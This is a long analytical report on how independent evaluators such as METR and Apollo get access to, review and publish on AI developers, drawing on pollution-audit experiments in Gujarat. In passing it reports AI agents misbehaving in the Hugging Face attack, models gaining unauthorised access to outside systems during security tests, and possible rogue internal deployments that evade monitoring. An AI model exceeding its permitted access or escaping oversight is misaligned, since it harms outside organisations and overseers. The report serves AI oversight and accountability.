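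OpenAI's protocols also provide for a delay between disclosing a problem to the company and publishing it. Computer security researchers commonly accept this so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company broke a promise, because publishing that wouldn't give criminals anything to exploit.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment either, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Transluce's published terms don't mention early termination or retaliation, but they let it take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. This would help most if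 a manager tried to obstruct the work and the committee disagreed with the manager.

Goodfire's agreement is harder to compare, because it resembles contract work more than an assessment.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce itself said its access was "not comparable" to employee-like access. Apollo called its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were blunter. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

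Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and one of three safety employees the company later fired. Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of the promise. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the agreements as a step under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, and did not mention Altman's promise.

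Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, defended the company's approach by saying that assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging key safety claims. An OpenAI spokesperson also told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could also ask to speak to employees OpenAI had not already approved.

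The argument about standards is only partly right. AEF-1 was in use by May 2026, and the open letter had appeared two months before OpenAI's announcement. But developers had not accepted either as binding, and the letter's signatories agreed that much work remained. A lack of standards might also explain why OpenAI began cautiously, but there were no more standards when Altman made the pledge than there were in November.

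Limited access has some merits. Evaluators with a precise question may learn more from the right records than from exploring a large company freely. Slack is also difficult to open to outsiders because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, such channels mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy. Employees might censor themselves or move their conversations elsewhere if they knew evaluators were reading. OpenAI could still give evaluators access to the channels of the teams they are assessing.

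OpenAI's limits on interviews are more damaging. Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for, and an evaluator who speaks only to approved employees relies on OpenAI to identify the ones with useful information.

### From an employee's remark to a public report

Suppose an OpenAI engineer has noticed that a monitoring system missed a week of an internal model's work. Apollo is assessing a claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. The missing week would weaken the evidence for this claim, because nobody would have been watching for attempts.

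Apollo's evaluators can talk directly with engineers whom OpenAI has pre-approved. If any other engineer approaches Apollo, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Under these rules, an engineer can't raise a substantive matter with Apollo without the company's knowledge.

Once the evaluator hears about the missing week, Apollo can investigate. But under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish the remark without either a formal attestation, in which OpenAI confirms the information, or independent evidence. If Apollo checks the monitoring records and finds the gap, it can report the gap without an attestation. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, such as the model's name or the system's design, but can't demand a redaction just because the finding is embarrassing.

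If the records that would settle the matter lie outside Apollo's agreed access, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI provides one, readers may learn that the company has confirmed a week without monitoring. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits its conclusions, for example by writing, "OpenAI declined to attest to information about its monitoring, so our confidence in this claim is lower." Readers would then know roughly what information was missing, but not what the engineer had noticed.

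There are good reasons for an attestation rule. Engineers can be mistaken, and printing a rumour in an evaluator's report would be unfair to OpenAI and hurt the evaluator's reputation. A formal statement also makes the company answerable if the information is false. And because Apollo can disclose refusals, a report with many of them would make OpenAI look bad.

But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked. If only a few approved employees knew about the monitoring failure, managers could probably guess who. Employees who foresee this may keep quiet, and neither Apollo nor its readers will know what they would have said. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for records first and requesting attestations in large batches, which would make it harder to trace any one attestation to a conversation.

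An independent channel to the Safety and Security Committee could also help, if the committee could investigate without telling managers who had raised the concern. A law on access would need to cover private interviews explicitly, because a right to inspect systems wouldn't protect the engineer.

### Bargaining as a group

The open letter and AEF-1 resemble the kind of coalition Emerson described. If every evaluator insisted on the same minimum terms, a developer could not avoid them by choosing a different evaluator.

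The evaluators in the coalition have kept working, whereas the booksellers who made AbeBooks give way took down their listings. The coalition's letter sets out what developers should offer, but its signatories did not promise to refuse anything less. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed it, and eight weeks later Transluce accepted narrower access, a broad redaction clause and a ban on publishing results about internal models.

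Transluce's decision may well have been sensible. It will see internal tests that outsiders normally can't, and it published the restrictions in advance so that readers can allow for them. If it had refused, OpenAI could have invited another evaluator, or none. Collective bargaining among evaluators is weak because each can do some good by accepting poor terms.

Evaluators did get one thing they asked for. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell readers how restrictions affected their work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of its agreement. The letter can't be the only reason, since METR's autumn assessment had already begun when it appeared. Developers may also grant this request more readily than others, because openness about restrictions makes a report more believable, while broader access exposes more of their secrets.

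AEF-1 could be useful even if evaluators don't threaten to refuse work. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare agreements that would otherwise use different words for similar restrictions. A new evaluator could see what METR obtained and ask for the same. Common terms would also reduce lock-in.

The standard would have more force if customers, insurers or governments accepted only evaluations that met it. A developer that offered worse terms would then get an evaluation they rejected, and evaluators wouldn't have to organise a boycott. A pooled fund could also support the standard, provided it paid only for evaluations that met the standard and kept paying evaluators that developers had dismissed.

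### Access and evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which the Washington research institute Brookings published soon after the pledges, raises the problem of making the results of this access useful. An evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and permission to open thousands of files and still be unable to support a particular claim about safety.

Apollo's claim about internal use is a good example. Suppose that one in every 10,000 records of a model's work contains an attempt at subversion, and that Apollo reads 10,000 records chosen at random. Even if it recognises every attempt it sees, it has a 37% chance of finding none. With 30,000 records, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures would not apply if OpenAI chose the records, because those with attempts might be less likely to reach Apollo. Readers therefore need to know how many records an evaluator examined,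 who selected them and how reliably its methods detect the behaviour.

Time and staffing also limit what evaluators can do with their access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and included about fifteen interviews. That may be enough to answer a few well-chosen questions, but a team of this size can't inspect everything a large AI company does, and evaluators need more staff to use any further access that developers promise.

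Apollo stated the four claims it would assess before it started, so readers will be able to see which ones it could support and which it had to leave open. In a general account of several months inside OpenAI, it would be easier to skip an awkward question.

Written terms also leave a lot of discretion to the people who apply them. A developer with the right to redact non-public information can remove one product name or most of the important evidence, and METR's autumn assessment was much closer to the second case. Strict terms can be less restrictive in practice than they look. OpenAI's right of approval did not stop METR, Apollo and Irregular from publishing reports on its models in 2025 and earlier, although readers can't tell from the contracts what those reports left out. Transluce's planned list of requests and refusals would provide some of the missing information, and similar lists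 from other evaluators would let readers compare how developers behave under similar contracts.

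## What happened when evaluators published criticism

Contracts set out only how a developer is allowed to respond to an unwelcome report. Most of the evidence of how developers actually respond comes from METR, which has publicly criticised OpenAI and Anthropic while depending on both for access to unreleased models.

An early complaint came in April 2025, when METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short period, using only simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have got better results out of the model. Hurried testing tends to make a model look less capable than it is, which suits a developer that wants to release it. The complaint was mild. METR described the limits of its own evidence and did not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything. OpenAI kept working with METR, which later that year used a checklist of assurances from OpenAI in its evaluation of GPT-5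 and published its recommendations for the gpt-oss tests with an account of how OpenAI had followed them up. Outsiders can't tell whether the complaint affected this cooperation.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of these reports or parts of them. In each, METR judged whether the evidence supported Anthropic's argument.

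The first report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR (2025) agreed. No rule required the review. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. It removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse the models or were commercially sensitive. METR saw the full text, and Anthropic (2025) asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, which gave readers a second opinion on the passages they could not see.

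For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed the company's employees. The questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about its training methods. But METR acknowledged that it had taken many answers on trust and that a developer determined to manipulate the review could have done so.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but called several supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). Anthropic showed METR five passages withheld from the public version, and METR received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

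Anthropic revised this report while METR was reviewing it. Corrections are welcome, but if a developer fixes every fault before publication, a review of the final text makes the developer's original work look better than it was. METR (2026) therefore published a review of each version and listed the differences between the two reviews.

The practice mattered more in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion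 on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR told readers to rely on its original review rather than the updated one, which anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

The harshest review was METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

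Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but altered no conclusion. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not soften the review after seeing it. The reviewers could still have left something out of their first draft because they knew about the veto, although they were evidently willing to use criticism as strong as "far from adequate".

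On November 5, METR published its fifth review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An early warning is supposed to leave time to prepare, and METR's judgement came almost four months after July 15.

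On the same day, METR published its heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Other experts most need to see this kind of evidence, since they might reasonably interpret it differently. Despite the redactions, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the main finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown.

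Anthropic had more formal power over the October review, which it could have vetoed, but it removed far more from the November assessment. This is probably because the November assessors used extensive company data, so they had more to report that Anthropic might want to redact. The October reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from.

METR does not seem to have lost access because of its criticism. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October, after the critical reviews of March and May, and there is no public sign that it has reduced this access since. Gyges had predicted that METR's staff would be well aware that Anthropic could remove them if they did not "play nice". Anthropic has not removed them despite the criticism, though it still could. Continued access also does not address Gyges's most serious objection, which was to METR's close ties to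 Anthropic.

The reviews also became more critical over the year, which suggests that familiarity wasn't making METR lenient. This is only weak evidence against the need for rotation, because the models also became more capable that year and METR learned more about the company, which could also explain the change.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk was low, all five times. The conclusion may have been correct. That is easy to believe for the May review, because METR relied partly on its own tests of a released model, which other evaluators could repeat. The November review relied more on private information, so it is harder for outsiders to check. All five reviews concerned models already in use, so they could embarrass Anthropic but not delay a launch, which gave Anthropic less reason to retaliate.

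### One report on four developers

For the Frontier Risk Report of early 2026, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication. METR made small edits in response to their comments but did not need their approval, which some earlier agreements had required.

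METR's main finding was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make such a deployment hard to stop.

METR noted a company's redactions in the public report only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also disclosed that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most careful authors would do the same, but a claim can be hard to defend because a company has withheld the evidence for it, and relevance leaves room for judgement. An evaluator that wanted to stay on good terms with a company could apply both standards a little more strictly to criticism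 than to praise without noticing.

Directing the criticism at four companies together probably made it easier to publish. No company could claim that METR had singled it out, and none was ranked below a rival. But this also meant that customers and officials could not use the report to put pressure on the worst performer.

Buck, who works at Redwood Research, describes this in a forum post as a choice between two purposes. Comparisons between developers are useful for pressing them to behave better, but may do harm if the purpose is to inform people about the overall level of risk, because they give developers more reason to withhold private information. METR chose the second purpose for its pilot, and Buck classifies the result as deliberately very hard to use for comparisons. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the same companies take part again, readers could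 at least see whether the industry is improving overall.

### Investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's summer investigation at OpenAI was a harder test of its independence because it concerned a real attack on another company rather than a possible future risk. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor conducted it over six days, and OpenAI had a broad right to redact their report.

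The news report *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation* (Reed, 2026) describes an investigation of tens of thousands of agents and more than a thousand transcripts. To read a thousand transcripts in six days, three people would each have to finish about 56 a day, which helps explain why the investigators relied so heavily on AI agents. METR's published title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is accurate about the work's length and subject. The investigators set out to explain what the agents did, not how OpenAI's managers had let it happen.

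OpenAI published its own technical report on the attack, so readers could compare it with an outside account. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi (2026), wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. He thought METR's report revealed far more, and that the agents' behaviour matched earlier warnings more closely than he had imagined possible. This is the opinion of one commentator who has long worried about such behaviour, but NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also credits the outside report with showing the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved.

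Redwood Research's involvement may have made it easier for the investigators to be frank. Buck writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to Redwood. An investigator from such an organisation has less to lose than one from METR, and can notice or object if a colleague becomes too cautious. Other joint investigations could also include an organisation that depends less on developers, as long as it has a say in the final text.

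METR still spoke publicly afterwards. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the attack on September 30. METR says that on October 22 it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out by one METR employee and one Redwood employee. In November, OpenAI included METR among its four embedded assessors.

An outside investigation can also expose a problem before the evaluator has written anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling records for METR found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic notified those affected, widened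 its search from about 141,000 records to 481 million, and reported finding nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have found the missing records anyway, but it found them while preparing material for METR, and METR did not have to criticise anyone. An evaluator that depended heavily on the company could prompt the same kind of correction.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the attack.

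Korbak, the technical contact for that investigation, wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. In a joint letter, the three added that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

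Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations, including continued work with outsiders. The memo also included the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

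These accounts partly overlap, since OpenAI's statement that the problem went *beyond* the work with an outside evaluator implies that this work was part of it. They differ on whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason OpenAI fired them. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle this, and employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private. METR might know what it received, but it declined to comment. It may have had a duty of confidentiality, and it also had a relationship with OpenAI to protect.

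The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is correct. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the cautious choice is to say little. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had already become more afraid to speak. They were making the complaint, so they were not neutral, but such fear would be understandable.

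Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, and that has not happened. But an evaluator can keep its contract and access and still learn less if employees stop talking to it. The worked example included the evaluator's own losses from candour but not this risk to its sources. Mandated access, pooled funding and rotation would not remove that risk. Employees would need written rules on what they may tell evaluators, and legal protection when they follow those rules.

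### What voluntary reviews leave out

METR published the reviews of May and October 2026 and the report on the Hugging Face attack, which a completely captured evaluator would not have done. This is strong evidence against complete capture, but much weaker evidence about smaller concessions, because readers can't tell from a published report whether a sentence was softened.

Developers also influence the public record by deciding when to invite a review, even if the evaluator is honest. In a hypothetical example, a company could invite a review on ten occasions and has a serious problem on three of them. It foresees two of the three problems and invites nobody on those occasions. The evaluator then writes eight reviews and finds one serious problem, a rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 30%. If the company can also withdraw silently after learning of that problem, the public sees seven favourable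 reviews and no bad ones.

Of the remedies, only a law requiring reviews on a fixed schedule would remove this kind of selection. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to appear periodically instead of following product launches, which makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering moment, but a company can still decline to take part.

Buck points out that if evaluators give their best guess about anything a developer doesn't disclose, a company that is doing surprisingly badly is better off saying nothing. Evaluators could assume the worst instead, but Buck adds that their scores would then no longer describe what they believe, and the company could tell its employees that the evaluators have no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers' safety practices, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little. Some employees of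 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then found the ratings less credible.

In its later reviews, METR gives separate verdicts on how large the risk probably is and whether the developer's evidence establishes this. In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence inadequate. Separate verdicts allow an evaluator to criticize the evidence of a developer that withholds information without exaggerating the danger. However, newspapers and customers may notice only the verdict on risk.

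Another problem arises when an evaluator knows more than it may publish. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he does not mean as an accusation, for turning private evidence into a public conclusion without revealing the evidence. This lets developers share secrets they would otherwise keep, but it also means readers have to trust the evaluator most in the cases they are least able to check. The problem applies to the redacted November assessment, but mostly not to tests on released models.

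The stakes have also been moderate so far. In the five Anthropic reviews, METR never concluded that the risk was high, so Anthropic never had to choose between METR's verdict and a valuable product. The investigation at OpenAI concerned something more serious, but the attack was already public when the investigators arrived. Buck expects current risks to remain inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. If so, developers and evaluators may behave well for years under mild pressure and then face a disagreement with much higher stakes, with little warning. A company that tolerated the phrase "far from adequate" in a review of a low risk might not tolerate being told to stop using a model.

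Nearly all these cases involve METR, which takes no fees from developers and is unusually secure financially. The pressure on METR came through access and working relationships, so pooled funding would have changed little. It might matter more to a small commercial evaluator that needs the next contract. If such an evaluator drops a criticism, or loses a client after making one in private, there may be no published report to study.

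## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to either the existing pollution audit system or a new one that changed who chose the auditors and how they were paid. They used back-checks on the audits, which can reveal whether an auditor softened a report.

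### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 a court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and wrote a report.

The court had added safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and they could lose the certificate for inaccurate reports. A team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

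Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably reporting measurements they had never taken. The regulator suspected this. One official had a "gut feeling" about some auditors but no proof, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (HKS Case Program, 2016).

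### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to accept the result.
- **A fixed fee from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per factory whatever they reported.
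- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- **Pay for accuracy, from the second year.** The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per factory. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

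The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment can't show whether companies would willingly pay into such a fund, or whether they would try to influence the people running it.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. This let the researchers compare how honestly auditors reported under each system.

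### False reports just under the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. A reading slightly under the limit probably looked less suspicious than a much lower one.

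The back-checks showed no such cluster under the limit. They would have if the explanation were innocent, for example if factories had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if a lenient regulator had set the limit at a level most of them could barely meet.

Across all pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits, and auditors under the old system falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80% but did not end it. Auditors still reported airborne particle readings just under the limit for 39% of the factories in the new system, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

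Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. The same firms could report more accurately when they had a reason to, which suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate.

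Gujarat's old system is as instructive for AI as the new one. Factories had a legal duty to submit to audits, which is a version of mandated access, and audit firms had to rotate after three years. Auditors still filed false reports on a large scale.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories under the new system. Most of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports that the reform cut air and water pollutants by 28%, which makes the result for air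 sound firmer than it was.

The average also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine because these factories had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

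### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed to the 80% reduction, because every factory under the new system got all four. There were too few factories to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected that some parts wouldn't work on their own. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, a lenient auditor would still get more work. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings.

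Two less certain comparisons suggest which parts of the new system mattered. Auditors reported more pollution under the new system from the first season, before accuracy affected their pay, so the other three parts together probably had an effect. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after falling for a year. But the researchers introduced this pay for all the new-system auditors at once, so something else that changed for them at the same time could have caused the rise.

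There was also tentative evidence that back-checks worked without any change in who paid the auditor. At factories under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if one of the factories they audited had recently had a back-check.

No such comparison isolates the effect of the central pool. People proposing a fund for AI evaluation can cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence for a package that includes a pool, but it doesn't show that a pool alone would have the same effect.

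### What India adopted

The regulator made most of the package permanent in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the factories pay a fixed price. Academic auditors recheck the work, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. 3ie attributes the reform partly to broad agreement among factories, auditors and officials that the old system had failed, and partly to the regulator's involvement in the research from the start. These accounts show that Gujarat changed its rules, but not that reports stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade if, for example, back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

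India's national rules of 2025 adopted less of the package. They provide for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules don't address conflicts of interest arising from payment. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* explains that if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report normally prevails. This protects against auditors who favour the factory, but it doesn't help if the government favours the factory.

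### Laboratory markets for audits

Laboratory experiments are a cheaper way to change one rule at a time. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* describes the usual design. Some participants play managers, who produce assets and sell them to other participants. The managers report each asset's value and hire auditors to verify the reports. The researchers know the true value, so they can see when an auditor approves a false report.

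In 2004, Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike used such a market to compare sessions in which managers could hire and fire auditors with sessions in which investors could. Auditors knowingly approved false reports significantly less often when investors had the power. The closest equivalent in AI would be for large customers, insurers or governments to choose the evaluator. But they would have to agree on one, and some might prefer a quick approval to an accurate report.

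In *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018) had an independent third party choose the auditor. The third party hired at random, and the researchers told the auditors they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly, even though good auditors were no more likely to be hired than bad ones. Quality rose further when the third party considered auditors' past accuracy.

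This result adds to the findings from Gujarat because it separates the effect of rewarding accuracy from that of random hiring. It doesn't separate the effect of random hiring from that of the statement about investors, because the researchers introduced the two together. But such a statement adds almost nothing to the cost of an audit. An AI evaluator's contract could name the public or a regulator as the client, even when the developer provides the office and the computers.

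### Bias that auditors do not notice

Most of these reforms assume that auditors know when they are being lenient, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often don't. Their theory of "moral seduction" holds that conflicts of interest can compromise people more than they realise.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in three experiments. The first involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five cases to which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

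The gap is modest, but the participants had reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and the participants had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction.

The second experiment put members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of experts. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers received a fixed fee, some received a share of the client's gains, and some had the prospect of more work from the client. These differences had no significant effect on their private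 estimates.

In the third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the two sides' estimates still differed by about $5 million. The advisers realised that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $1.1 million, when their estimates were about $2.4 million above the experts'.

These results don't show that pay is unimportant. The second experiment had only 56 advisers, about nine for each combination of client and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The advisers had also begun by helping one side in a negotiation, whereas most AI evaluators never have to argue a developer's case. A firm that sells a developer's models or helps train them comes closer to doing so.

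Unconscious bias is probably a bigger problem in AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat, where auditors who invented pollution readings knew they were doing it. An evaluator deciding whether a risk is "low" or "very low" is more like the accountants judging unclear cases, and may sincerely choose the answer the developer would prefer. A fixed fee from a neutral fund might not correct this bias if the evaluator still thinks of the developer as the client.

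### How far the results apply to AI

Random assignment works only if the company has to accept the evaluator. According to the HKS Case Program, a group of factory owners in Gujarat sued in 2005 to end the audit scheme, arguing that the regulator never used the reports, and lost in 2010. A factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and losing its water and electricity.

Even so, about 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others took the risk of not reporting. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that especially dirty factories were among those that didn't report under the old system. In a voluntary AI scheme, a developer that drew a strict evaluator could decline the evaluation. Random assignment and pooled funding therefore both need a rule that requires developers to give evaluators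 access, with a real penalty for refusal.

Gujarat's regulator could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all trained to take the same measurements. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. A lottery among OpenAI's four embedded assessors might send an interpretability company to investigate an incident that METR was better qualified to investigate. A body that matched evaluators to tasks would avoid this, but its staff would have to use their judgement, which would give developers a reason to lobby them.

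Assigning evaluators to developers can still help when only two or three groups are qualified, because a developer can't reward a lenient group by choosing it again. The developer could still offer that group other work or try to buy it.

South Korea has used assignment more selectively. Its financial regulator can impose an auditor on a company with suspect accounts, according to *A Modest Proposal for Auditor Independence*, an article from the Smith School of Business. The article describes research in which Korean companies adopted somewhat more cautious accounting to avoid this, though it also promotes a similar proposal by one of the school's professors. An AI regulator could likewise assign evaluators only to developers that had a serious incident or whose earlier reports failed a back-check, which would require fewer evaluators than assigning one to every developer.

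**The length of an assignment.** A pollution auditor can measure a chimney in a day, but an embedded evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year for financial auditors, who also have to learn a client's books. Assignments that long would make sense for embedded evaluators too, although they would give evaluators more time to become attached to the developer.

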